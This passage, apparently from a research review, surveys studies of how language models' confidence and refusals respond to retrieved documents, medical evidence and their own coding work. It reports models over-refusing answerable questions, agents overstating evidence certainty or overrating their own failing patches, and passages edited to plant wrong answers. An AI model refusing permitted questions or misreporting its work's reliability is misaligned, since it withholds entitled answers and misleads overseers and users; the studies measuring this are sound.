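These Brier scores leave out every question that the model refused, so each column covers a somewhat different set of questions. The refusals themselves show the harm from irrelevant passages more clearly. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published rates correspond to these counts out of 300 questions:

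| Documents | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 172 | 8 |
| Ten irrelevant | 32 | 159 | 109 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 259 | 41 | 0 |

Irrelevant passages made the model refuse 101 more questions, but it gave only 13 fewer wrong answers. It gave 88 fewer right ones.

The researchers classified 152 of the 300 questions as ones the model should have answered. When given ten irrelevant passages, the model refused 54 of those (35.5%) and 55 of the other 148 (37.2%), the two rates reported in the first section. These rates are so close that its refusals were little better than random.

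Whether it is an error to refuse a question the model can answer from its own knowledge depends on the system's purpose. A company that wants answers only from its own manuals would prefer a refusal when the manuals don't contain the answer. Zhou and colleagues want a system that uses both the documents and the model's own knowledge, and by that standard the refusal is an error.

They tried two ways of training the model to refuse better. R-tuning trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it has answered wrong. In-context fine-tuning adds passages to the training prompts. In one version, all the passages were irrelevant, and the target was the correct answer if the model knew it and "I don't know" otherwise. In another, the prompts mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, and the target was always the correct answer.

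The results with ten irrelevant passages were as follows. The last column is a Brier score that takes refusals into account, and the proper refusal rates can be calculated from the other published figures.

| Training | Refused, should answer | Refused, should refuse | Right answer or proper refusal | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 37.2% | 29.0% | 0.325 |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 75.7% | 45.7% | 0.408 |
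| In-context, irrelevant passages | 27.0% | 58.1% | 62.0% | 0.216 |
| In-context, mixed passages | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 0.189 |

R-tuning mostly made the model refuse more questions of every kind. Training with irrelevant passages made refusals more selective, opening a gap of 31 percentage points between the two refusal rates. The model trained on mixed passages had the best Brier score but never refused. Better calibration also didn't bring more refusals in the reasoning models, which stated better confidence but declined fewer questions.

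The model trained with irrelevant passages was better at refusing, but it also refused too often when the documents were good. Given one relevant passage among nine irrelevant ones, it refused 23% of the questions, including many whose answer was in the passages. The untrained model refused none and answered 86.3% correctly. The trained model had apparently learned to rely on what it had memorized and ignore the passages.

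### Noisy passages and stated confidence

In the NOVA study, Liu and colleagues looked more closely at how different kinds of unhelpful text affect stated confidence. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With three passages from an ordinary Wikipedia search, each model's average ECE over four question sets was between 0.41 and 0.58. This is very poor calibration, but a confident model can have a high ECE just because the questions are hard, so these figures don't show that the search caused the problem.

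A controlled test came closer to identifying the cause. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B first answered questions from two sets using one passage that contained the correct answer. The researchers then added two passages of the same kind, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and measured the change.

Adding two passages that supported a wrong answer did the most damage. ECE rose by 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for R1-Distill-Llama, and AUROC fell by 9.1% and 16.1%. More mistakes were to be expected, since the correct passage was outnumbered two to one, but the models' average confidence stayed about the same as it had been without the contradicting passages.

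Adding passages unrelated to the question raised average confidence, even though such passages can't change the probability that an answer is correct and the passage with the answer was still there. AUROC fell by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for R1-Distill-Llama. Passages on the right topic that lacked the answer also raised confidence, but AUROC fell less (4.6% and 10.7%). These results are the clearest sign in these experiments that adding text can make a model more confident regardless of what the text says, although they come from two small models.

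Liu and colleagues then trained the models to judge the passages before stating a confidence. They sampled several responses per question from the model itself and kept about 2,000 that judged the passages correctly, followed a set of rules and gave a confidence close to the outcome. Under these rules, the model should ignore irrelevant passages, and rely on its own knowledge when passages conflict or none helps. The second rule is slightly too simple, because a thorough search that finds no support for an answer is some evidence against that answer.

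The training lowered Llama's average ECE from 0.411 to 0.266 and raised its AUROC from 0.605 to 0.751. Training on the same answers and confidence figures without the passage judgements helped Llama less (ECE 0.353, AUROC 0.686) and made ECE worse in both models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The gains carried over from written passages to an ordinary search, where training lowered Llama's ECE from 0.472 to 0.193. So a model of this size can learn to take the quality of its documents into account, though the untrained models did this badly.

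### Confidence on medical questions

Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions from medical exams and used the token probability of the chosen option as confidence. They compared results with no documents, with a text explaining the correct answer, and with three texts taken from unrelated questions. They measured calibration error with a variant of ECE that puts an equal number of answers in each bin.

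The table shows results for three of the models on MedMCQA, which has four options per question, with the documents placed before the question. The average confidence combines the published figures for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Documents | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 60.5% | 63% | 4.0 |
| | Explains the answer | 90.0% | 81% | 9.4 |
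| | Unrelated | 45.7% | 66% | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 49.2% | 61% | 12.1 |
| | Explains the answer | 89.5% | 81% | 8.6 |
| | Unrelated | 47.3% | 59% | 11.9 |
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | None | 51.5% | 57% | 5.6 |
| | Explains the answer | 86.1% | 96% | 9.8 |
| | Unrelated | 51.8% | 85% | 33.7 |

Calibration error for the largest Qwen model rose in both conditions with documents, but for opposite reasons. Given the explanation, the model became much more accurate but its confidence didn't rise enough to match, so it was underconfident, with an error of 9.4. Given unrelated texts, its accuracy fell by almost 15 percentage points while its confidence rose slightly, so it was overconfident, with an error of 20.4. The first error is a much smaller worry for users, both because it is lower and because it comes from underconfidence.

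Ozaki and colleagues conclude that unrelated documents rarely increase confidence and that Qwen and Phi can judge whether a document is relevant to the answer. The Qwen results mostly support this, since the explanation raised confidence by about 20 points and the unrelated texts changed it by at most 3. The Phi results don't support it, because three unrelated texts raised Phi's average confidence from 57% to 85% without improving its accuracy.

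Other models' responses to the documents were unrelated to self-knowledge. For example, Llama-3.1-70B got 59% of the questions right without documents and about 21% with documents of any kind, even when they explained the correct answer. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model was probably failing to handle the prompt. The published confidence figures with documents for a second question set, PubMedQA, are copies of the MedMCQA figures, so they can't be used as a check.

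### Sufficient context and what newer models do

The idea that models abstain less when they have documents goes back to *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an influential study of models from 2024. The study calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer need not be true, so one can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled the contexts, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases.

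Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet documents reduced its abstention rate from 84.1% to 52%. The rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this fall is desirable, because documents that contain the answer remove the need to abstain. More troublingly, models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient.

Abstaining whenever the context was insufficient would not have been a good rule either, because the best models still answered 35–62% of those questions correctly. They did so from memory, by guessing between two options, or because a passage supplied the one step they were missing. Joren and colleagues got better results by training a simple classifier on the model's confidence and the label for sufficient context. At a given rate of answering, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2–10% over confidence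 alone, which implies that the models' confidence did not fully reflect whether the documents were sufficient.

Newer models behave differently in at least one respect. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 27 models on questions about the video game Minecraft. The retrieval system could search only wiki pages from before April 2025, and 300 of the 1,000 questions concerned items that the wiki documented later. The main measure is the share of these 300 on which a model admits that it lacks the answer:

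| | Admits it lacks the answer | Accuracy on the answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Documents raised abstention here instead of lowering it. In 33 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, the models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so they weren't simply growing more cautious. Unlike the 2024 study's measure, this one covers only questions that nothing in the search index could answer. The starting point also differed. Without documents, these models abstained on only about one in six of the unanswerable questions, which left plenty of room to improve.

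Documents may help models abstain by making missing information easy to notice. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Llama 3.3 70B invented a figure of 8 points without documents (the correct figure is 4). It abstained when given retrieved pages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour but not copper. With the pages, Qwen3 32B instead declared that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item" and so gave 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures, because old pages can't show that an item doesn't exist now. The models were not warned in the prompt that the game might have changed, but the results on retrieval hold even if denials count as abstentions.

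Letting the models request up to two further searches undid part of the benefit. It significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of the 40 combinations and raised accuracy by less than a point. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about a "Sulfur Cube", then searched again, found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. Each extra passage gives a model another chance to find something that looks like an answer, so the problem may be worse for agents that search the web many times.

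Correct abstention had no significant association with a model's size or release date, though larger models were more accurate. Training for abstention didn't solve the problem either. Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was trained from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Commercial models from 2024 and 2025 show the same trade-off. In *RefusalBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at refusing flawed single-document questions, scoring 73.0%, but it scored only 36.1% when there were several documents. GPT-4o refused nearly all the single-document questions it should have, but also refused over 60% of the answerable ones. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions for which it had enough information, the highest rate of any model tested.

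### When the documents only seem to contain an answer

In all of these tests, a document that contains an answer usually contains the right one. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) separated the presence of an answer from its correctness. Three small models were given the same questions with either five near-miss passages, or four near-miss passages and one passage edited to support a wrong answer. For a question about who sang a certain song, for example, the edit replaced Tami Lynn with Anne Archer and changed nothing else.

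The models were instructed to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, each model answered at most 1% of the questions. With the edited passage, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Telling the models to reason about the context first lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

The contrast between 1% and 41.6% shows that the decision to answer depends on whether the documents appear to contain an answer. Answering from an edited passage is arguably not a failure to follow instructions, because the passage still counts as sufficient context under the 2024 definition and nothing else in the input contradicts it. The models got only 12% of these questions right without documents, so they could rarely have spotted the swap from memory.

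The other experiments best fit the view that confidence and willingness to answer rise most when a passage contains what looks like an answer, whether it is the right one, a planted one or a fact about Magma Cubes. Simply having text present has a smaller effect that varies by model. It raised confidence a great deal in Phi-3.5 and hardly at all in Qwen2.5.

The model's own knowledge has surprisingly little influence once there are documents in the input, as Qwen's nearly random refusals showed, but a second run without documents can recover some of it. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's uncertainty with and without ten irrelevant passages to judge whether it knew the answer by itself, and considered refusal only if it didn't. Compared with a simple confidence cut-off, this reduced refusals of questions the untrained model should have answered from 77.0% to 28.2%, and raised the share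 of right answers and proper refusals from 43.7% to 52.3%.

The same idea works less well against misleading passages. Setiawan had the models abstain whenever a confident answer from memory disagreed with the answer from the documents. The models then answered only 13.3% of the questions that came with an edited passage, but they also refused about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from reliable documents. A disagreement shows that the memory or the document is wrong, and in small models it is often the memory.

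## Experiments with conflicting studies and different study populations

The names planted in Setiawan's passages were false, but a document can also mislead when all its figures are correct. Medical trials are the best-studied case. A trial's result may be due to chance, especially if few patients had the measured outcome. It may be biased, for example because many people dropped out of one group. The researchers may have chosen a comparison treatment or an outcome other than the one the reader has in mind. The participants may have been much older or sicker than the person asking.

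Checking whether the document contains an answer won't reveal any of these problems, because the document does contain one. Such a trial could count as sufficient context under the 2024 definition. A calibrated model's confidence has to reflect both the study's results and how well the study fits the question.

### An invented example with two trials

In a made-up example, researchers run two trials of a drug for preventing heart attacks. The first trial has 1,000 high-risk patients in each group, and the drug cuts their five-year risk from 20% to 15%. The second has 10,000 low-risk patients in each group, and the drug cuts their risk from 2.0% to 1.9%.

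A low-risk patient asks a model how much the drug would help, and the search returns only the first trial. The model would probably reply that the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 20% to 15%, or by a quarter, and it might add that it is 95% confident. This is a correct account of the trial, but it is badly wrong for this patient:

| Basis for the answer | Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 low-risk patients |
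|---|---|
| First trial, difference in risk (20% − 15%) | 50 |
| First trial, relative reduction (a quarter of 2.0%) | 5 |
| Second trial, difference in risk (2.0% − 1.9%) | 1 |

The figure of 50 is impossible, since only 20 in 1,000 of these patients would have a heart attack without the drug. The figure of 5 is a reasonable guess for someone who knows only the first trial, because it assumes the drug removes the same fraction of the risk in everyone, but it is five times the benefit in the second trial.

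The two trials may not conflict, even though the relative reduction is 25% in one and 5% in the other. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 9% to a 38% reduction in the first trial and from a 22% reduction to a 16% increase in the second. A drug that cuts everyone's risk by 15% would fit both. Only the first result is statistically significant, and a model that relied on that difference alone would still report a contradiction.

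### Models and reviewers with the same studies

Researchers deal with these problems in systematic reviews, where they search for all the studies on a question, judge their quality and combine the results. Cochrane, a non-profit, publishes many of the most respected reviews in medicine. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into a benchmark called MedEvidence. They gave 24 models each question with the studies behind the finding, so a failed search could not explain a wrong answer.

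Each question is about whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The five possible answers are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". "Insufficient data" means the studies don't provide enough data to analyse the question. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the data but could not draw a conclusion.

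The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty of the evidence, which Cochrane reviewers rate as very low, low, moderate or high. It also rose with the share of studies that individually supported the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies supported it and 41% of the time when none did.

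That second trend is partly a result of the method for DeepSeek V3, because the researchers used the same model to decide what each study showed on its own. If a question had only one study, "full agreement" meant that DeepSeek V3 had already drawn the right answer from it. But accuracy also rose with agreement for other models, which suggests that they mostly repeat what the studies report and do badly when the reviewers had reason to reach a different conclusion.

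Of the five possible answers, the models did worst on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect", and every model got only a small share of these right. Even the better models rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often said "no difference" instead. "No difference" is a finding about the treatment, while "uncertain effect" means that the treatment might help, harm or do nothing.

One question concerned a serious bowel disease in premature infants. The only study had 87 infants, with two cases in one group and none in the other. It found no significant difference, but a study this small would miss even a large one. Only DeepSeek V3, of the 24 models, got the question right. It cited the small sample and answered "uncertain effect".

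Other errors correspond to the remaining reasons why a correct study can fail to answer a question:

- **Outcome:** One question asked about all coronavirus infections when schools tested pupils' contacts daily instead of sending them home. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" from a result on infections with symptoms. It also didn't mention the missing test results that had made the reviewers doubt the study. No model got this question right.
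- **Comparison:** Asked whether two doses of a cholera vaccine were better than a placebo, DeepSeek V3 compared two doses with three.
- **Analysis:** In a trial of methylphenidate for fatigue, patients on the drug improved significantly and those on placebo did not. All 24 models missed the correct answer, "no difference", which the reviewers had reached by comparing the two groups' improvements directly.

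DeepSeek V3 also made the opposite mistake of being too doubtful. Three trials of a device for preventing strokes found no significant benefit in their main analyses, and 16 of the 24 models correctly answered "no difference". DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" because a secondary analysis in one trial looked favourable. So a general instruction to be more doubtful would not fix all its errors.

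Polzak and colleagues tried a more specific instruction, which told models to summarise each article, describe its design and population, grade its evidence, and then answer from the summaries. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped the five weakest models but hurt several of the strongest, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. The summaries may have left out details that the models could use in the original text, so this doesn't show that thinking about study quality is harmful. Reasoning training didn't reliably help either. DeepSeek V3 did better than the reasoning model R1, while a Llama model distilled from R1 did better than the ordinary Llama.

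Polzak and colleagues describe the models as overconfident because they tended to pick a definite answer when the reviewers had not. The researchers did not measure confidence, since they neither asked for probabilities nor calculated calibration error. A model forced to choose one of five answers might say "no difference" with only 40% confidence. As with the climate statements, it could also be 95% confident in its answer that the evidence is uncertain.

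### Summaries that widen a study's conclusions

A low-risk patient can tell that the first invented trial doesn't apply to them only if the model mentions that its participants were at high risk. Models often omit such details. In *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models*, Yun, Trikalinos and colleagues (2023) showed model-written reviews to 16 experts on systematic reviews, and eight worried that the texts were too broad.

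In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for three ways of broadening a study's conclusion: dropping the limits on whom a result covers, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles.

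The dulaglutide trial is an example of the first kind. Its conclusion was that two specified weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. Llama 3.3 70B summarized the drug as effective and safe for young people with type 2 diabetes, without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of them did so much more often, and for most models an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies made this worse:

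| Model | Broad conclusion, simple request | Broad conclusion, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Human experts had summarized the same full articles for a medical newsletter, and their summaries did not contain significantly more broad conclusions than the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

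Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude models because their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this again confuses an uncertain effect with no difference. It wrote broad conclusions for 40% of the medical abstracts, twice the share in the originals. ChatGPT-4.5's share was almost the same, at 41%, and did differ significantly from the originals. Compared with the original abstracts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet widened 22 conclusions and narrowed 2. If widening and narrowing were equally likely, a split that uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 tries.

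Some broader conclusions are harmless. One summary counted as broader because it used the wording coffee "does not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat, while the abstract used "did not". Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries only with the original wording and did not judge whether the evidence supported the wider claim. The percentages therefore overstate how often a reader would form a false belief, but they do show that a model's summary is an unreliable guide to which people a study applies to.

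### Documents that contradict each other

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) measured models' confidence, which MedEvidence and the summary study did not. It used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered with no pages, one page, or both pages in either order. A model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen answer, out of "yes" and "no".

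The table gives averages over the six models. The last column, calculated from the published changes, shows how average confidence differs from its level when the model sees only the correct page.

| Pages | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.665 | |
| Correct | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.813 | |
| Incorrect | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.477 | −5 points |
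| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.754 | −5 points |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.654 | −6 points |

Confidence fell by 5 or 6 points in all three cases with an incorrect page, while accuracy fell by 9 to 49 points. The models' confidence evidently responded to the presence of an incorrect page, but not to how much it reduced accuracy. When the models saw only the incorrect page, their confidence did not help identify wrong answers (AUROC 0.477).

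The two rows with both pages are stronger evidence of a problem than the figures for the incorrect page alone. The prompt told the models to answer from the text provided, so a model that repeated the incorrect page was following instructions. When the models were given both pages, they had the same information in each row and only the order was different. Reversing the order changed 18.6% of the answers on average. Qwen3-8B, asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, said "yes" with almost 100% confidence when the correct page came first and "no" with almost 100% confidence when it came second.

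An ideal forecaster would give the same answer in both orders. By Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an answer by a factor that depends on its strength. If the odds start at 1 to 1, a strong study in favour might multiply them by 4 and a weaker study against might halve them. The result is 2 to 1, or 67%, whichever study comes first. Search engines are designed to put better pages at the top, so a model might reasonably give the first page slightly more weight, but this can't justify near-certainty in opposite answers when the order is reversed.

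Models can make these errors even when they detect the conflict. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models detected a conflict between documents more than 89.8% of the time, yet the order of the documents still affected whether they changed their answers. In some cases, paraphrases of one document swayed the smaller models more than separate documents did, although a paraphrase adds no evidence. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar error. Agents that write research reports may overlook a contradiction and rely on whichever source they found first.

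Han and colleagues also tested having the models abstain when their confidence was low. Keeping only the most confident quarter of answers lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on average when the models were given only the incorrect page, but raised it by 9.7 points when they were given both pages with the incorrect one first. The researchers then trained a classifier to detect confident mistakes and combined its output with the model's confidence, which raised accuracy by a further 33.4 points in the first case and 14.4 in the second. However, they trained a separate classifier for each arrangement of pages, using questions with known answers, and in a deployed system the arrangement would be unknown.

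*RefusalBench* reports the stated confidence of larger models, although it combines contradictions with five other defects, such as ambiguity and false premises. Expected calibration error was between 0.406 and 0.580 when the models answered and between 0.226 and 0.519 when they refused. They stated the maximum confidence in more than 73% of their responses, but only 40–69% were right. A refusal counted as right only if the model also named the correct type of defect, so some of this error comes from models detecting a defect but misnaming it. Allowing models to reason more did not improve their refusals.

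### How newer agents word uncertain evidence

Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents built on more recent models against Cochrane reviews. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) hid the reviews from agents and had them draw conclusions from other sources on the web. They scored each conclusion from 0 to 1, based on how many of its facts the review supported and how many of the review's facts it covered. The best of the first eight systems scored 0.337, and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411.

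This score measures completeness and accuracy, not confidence, but the researchers also read 20 of the agents' logs to see what had gone wrong. In 18 of them, the agent made mistakes in combining the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of a "very uncertain" finding or giving an effect size that was in none of its sources. Only 6 had problems with finding or choosing sources.

In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) directly tested whether the wording of an answer fits the certainty of the evidence. The convention is to state a high-certainty effect plainly, write "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty, and call an effect "very uncertain" if certainty is very low. Four open-weight agents answered 65 questions three times each. The questions came from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, and the agents were free to find the source review.

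The agents usually found the review and reported its conclusion correctly. They misjudged the certainty of the evidence by more than one level in only 2–4% of runs, but in 19–33% they described the effect in words that didn't match that certainty. In nearly all of these mismatches, the answer had named an acceptable level of certainty. Mismatches were most common for low-certainty evidence (48% of runs) and rare for very-low-certainty evidence (5%), perhaps because a review that calls an effect "very uncertain" is hard to paraphrase confidently.

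Agents that had read the review used wording that was too strong in 18% of their answers. Some of these cases are debatable, because almost half of all the overstated answers in the study said plainly that a treatment made little or no difference, and Gumus leaves it to physicians to decide whether this deserves a penalty. Even so, the result shows that an agent can read the right level of certainty, repeat it, and still write a sentence that conveys more confidence.

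When Gumus hid the reviews, most errors instead understated the certainty of the evidence. Of 17 failed answers examined in detail, 10 rated the evidence as less certain than the reviewers had, and 2 rated it as more certain. In those 10 answers, the agents accurately reported what they could find but could not see the combined analysis behind the reviewers' higher rating. Their lower ratings were therefore reasonable, although they counted as errors.

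### Whether a review is a fair standard of truth

Cochrane reviewers follow published methods and explain their ratings, so their conclusions are a better standard than any single document. But a conclusion about conflicting evidence is partly a judgement. Suppose two equally careful teams, choosing from MedEvidence's five answers, would agree on 80% of questions. A model that reproduced one team's judgement perfectly would agree with the second team 80% of the time. If it stated 95% confidence, it would look overconfident when scored against that second team's answers, even if its reasoning was as good as the reviewers'.

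Checking answers against a review also involves judgement. Two doctors in the study by Jung and colleagues decided whether a review supported a model's statement, contradicted it or did neither. They agreed on only 69% of the statements.

MedEvidence treats "lower" as the correct answer if reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" something, so a cautious model that answered "uncertain effect" was marked wrong. If they wrote that there was "no significant difference", the correct answer became "no difference", although that phrase can also describe a study too small to show whether there was one. Some of the models' confusion between these answers may therefore come from the labels. The reviewers could also use information that the models lacked, since only 114 of the 329 articles were available in full. This may help explain why all the models failed on 53 of the 284 questions.

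Contradictory web pages can be just as hard to label. The page that supposedly proves that exercise lowers cholesterol says that exercise raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, and lowers triglycerides, a different kind of fat. The opposing page says that exercise doesn't lower cholesterol directly, and both claims could be true.

Reviews also go out of date. For 29 of Gumus's questions, the new review's conclusion could be compared with an earlier version's, and 11 had changed. One agent found a Cochrane review from 2020 and correctly reported its low certainty, but the current review finds no difference, with high certainty. This was still the agent's mistake, because the old review's record showed that newer ones existed. An agent with no way to find a newer review would be wrong for a reason it could not have known.

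The results of later, larger trials would be a better test of calibration than a reviewer's judgement. A model could read the earlier studies and give a range for each new trial's result, and researchers could count how often the results fell within the ranges. However, suitable trials are slow and expensive, and the model must not have seen their results in training.

### What a calibrated answer would contain

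Gumus's scoring rules are a useful starting point. They give an answer credit for reporting the direction of the effect, its size with a confidence interval, the certainty of the evidence, the reason for any doubt, and harms, and for using wording that matches the certainty. An answer about an individual also needs the person's baseline risk and a comparison between that person and the study participants.

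A good answer to the low-risk patient in the invented example might be that about 20 in 1,000 people like them have a heart attack within five years. In the one trial of such people, the drug prevented about 1 of the 20, but the data are compatible with anything from 5 fewer heart attacks to 3 more. The answer could also include the much larger benefit in high-risk patients, which makes a small real benefit for this patient more likely but doesn't mean they can expect a large one.

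This answer is better than abstaining, even though the evidence is mixed. *RefusalBench* treats refusal as correct when a document gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. That makes sense if the user needs one exact figure, but many users would rather see both figures with their sources. In medicine, studies of the same treatment nearly always differ somewhat, so a model that abstained whenever studies differed would rarely answer.

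A single confidence figure can't replace the details, because different claims about the same evidence warrant very different levels of confidence. The model can be almost 100% confident that it has reported the second trial correctly. Based on that trial alone, and treating all effect sizes as equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 70% chance that the drug prevents any heart attacks in low-risk patients and about a 2% chance that it prevents at least 5 per 1,000. If the model reports only that it is 95% confident the drug works, the patient can't tell which of these claims the figure refers to.

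## Experiments in which agents judge their own work

Programming tasks are well suited to studying agents' self-knowledge because a program either passes its tests or fails them. An agent has more evidence about its success than a model that answers a question, because it can read the code, see its attempts fail and inspect the result. If it uses that evidence well, its confidence should become more accurate as it works.

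### Estimates before and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents judge their own work on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. The average task requires changing 107 lines in about four files. Three models each attempted every task once.

A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the first agent's chance of success. It could read the files but could not edit them or run code. In one version, it made the estimate before the work began, based on the task and the existing code. In another, it made the estimate after the work and also saw the first agent's proposed changes (the patch). In a third, it saw the patch and had to look for bugs before giving its estimate. Using the same model for both agents keeps ability constant, but the second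 agent doesn't remember what the first one tried.

Some of the average estimates below are the success rate plus the published overconfidence gap.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
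| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

All three models were badly overconfident. The estimates they gave after finishing the work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Every Brier score in the table is worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

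For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better, as measured by AUROC, than those made after it, although the later judge had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking patch makes the judge more confident, while a judge without one has to consider what makes the task hard. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the judge gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. After seeing a neat patch, the judge gave 82%, but the patch failed.

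The evidence for this pattern is weak. The 95% interval for Claude's AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and GPT's intervals overlap even more. The intervals are wide because AUROC compares successes with failures, and Claude had only 27 successes. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three differences point the same way. But if the two kinds of estimate were equally good, three independent differences would still point the same way a quarter of the time. These differences are also not fully independent, because the models worked on the same tasks.

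A safer conclusion is that the patch didn't help the judges as much as it should have. Both estimates concern the same attempt, so seeing the patch could not worsen an ideal forecaster's expected Brier score. GPT's score got worse by 0.07 and Claude's by 0.02. Only Gemini's improved, from a very poor starting point.

Models might also overrate their own patches because they recognise the style. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT's average estimate was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, which Kaddour and colleagues interpret as a preference for its own work. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% against 72% for its own. GPT solved more of the tasks, so both models may have rated its patches higher because they were better. Both models' estimates were too high for both sets of patches.

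### Falling confidence during the work

The researchers also had a judge read the record of the work so far when the agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. If the judge could recognise a failing run before it ended, the operator could save time and money by stopping the run or calling in a person.

| | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex: average estimate | 67% | 63% | 47% |
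| GPT-5.2-Codex: AUROC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: average estimate | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro: AUROC | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: average estimate | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: AUROC | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Confidence fell in all three models, in successful runs as well as failed ones. Claude's dropped by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so an operator who stopped the runs with the largest drops would probably have stopped a larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 over the run, but its AUROC stayed near 0.5. Its estimates became lower in general, but they didn't get better at separating successful runs from failed ones.

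Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes, that rise could easily be due to chance. The size of the drop in its confidence was not significantly related to the outcome.

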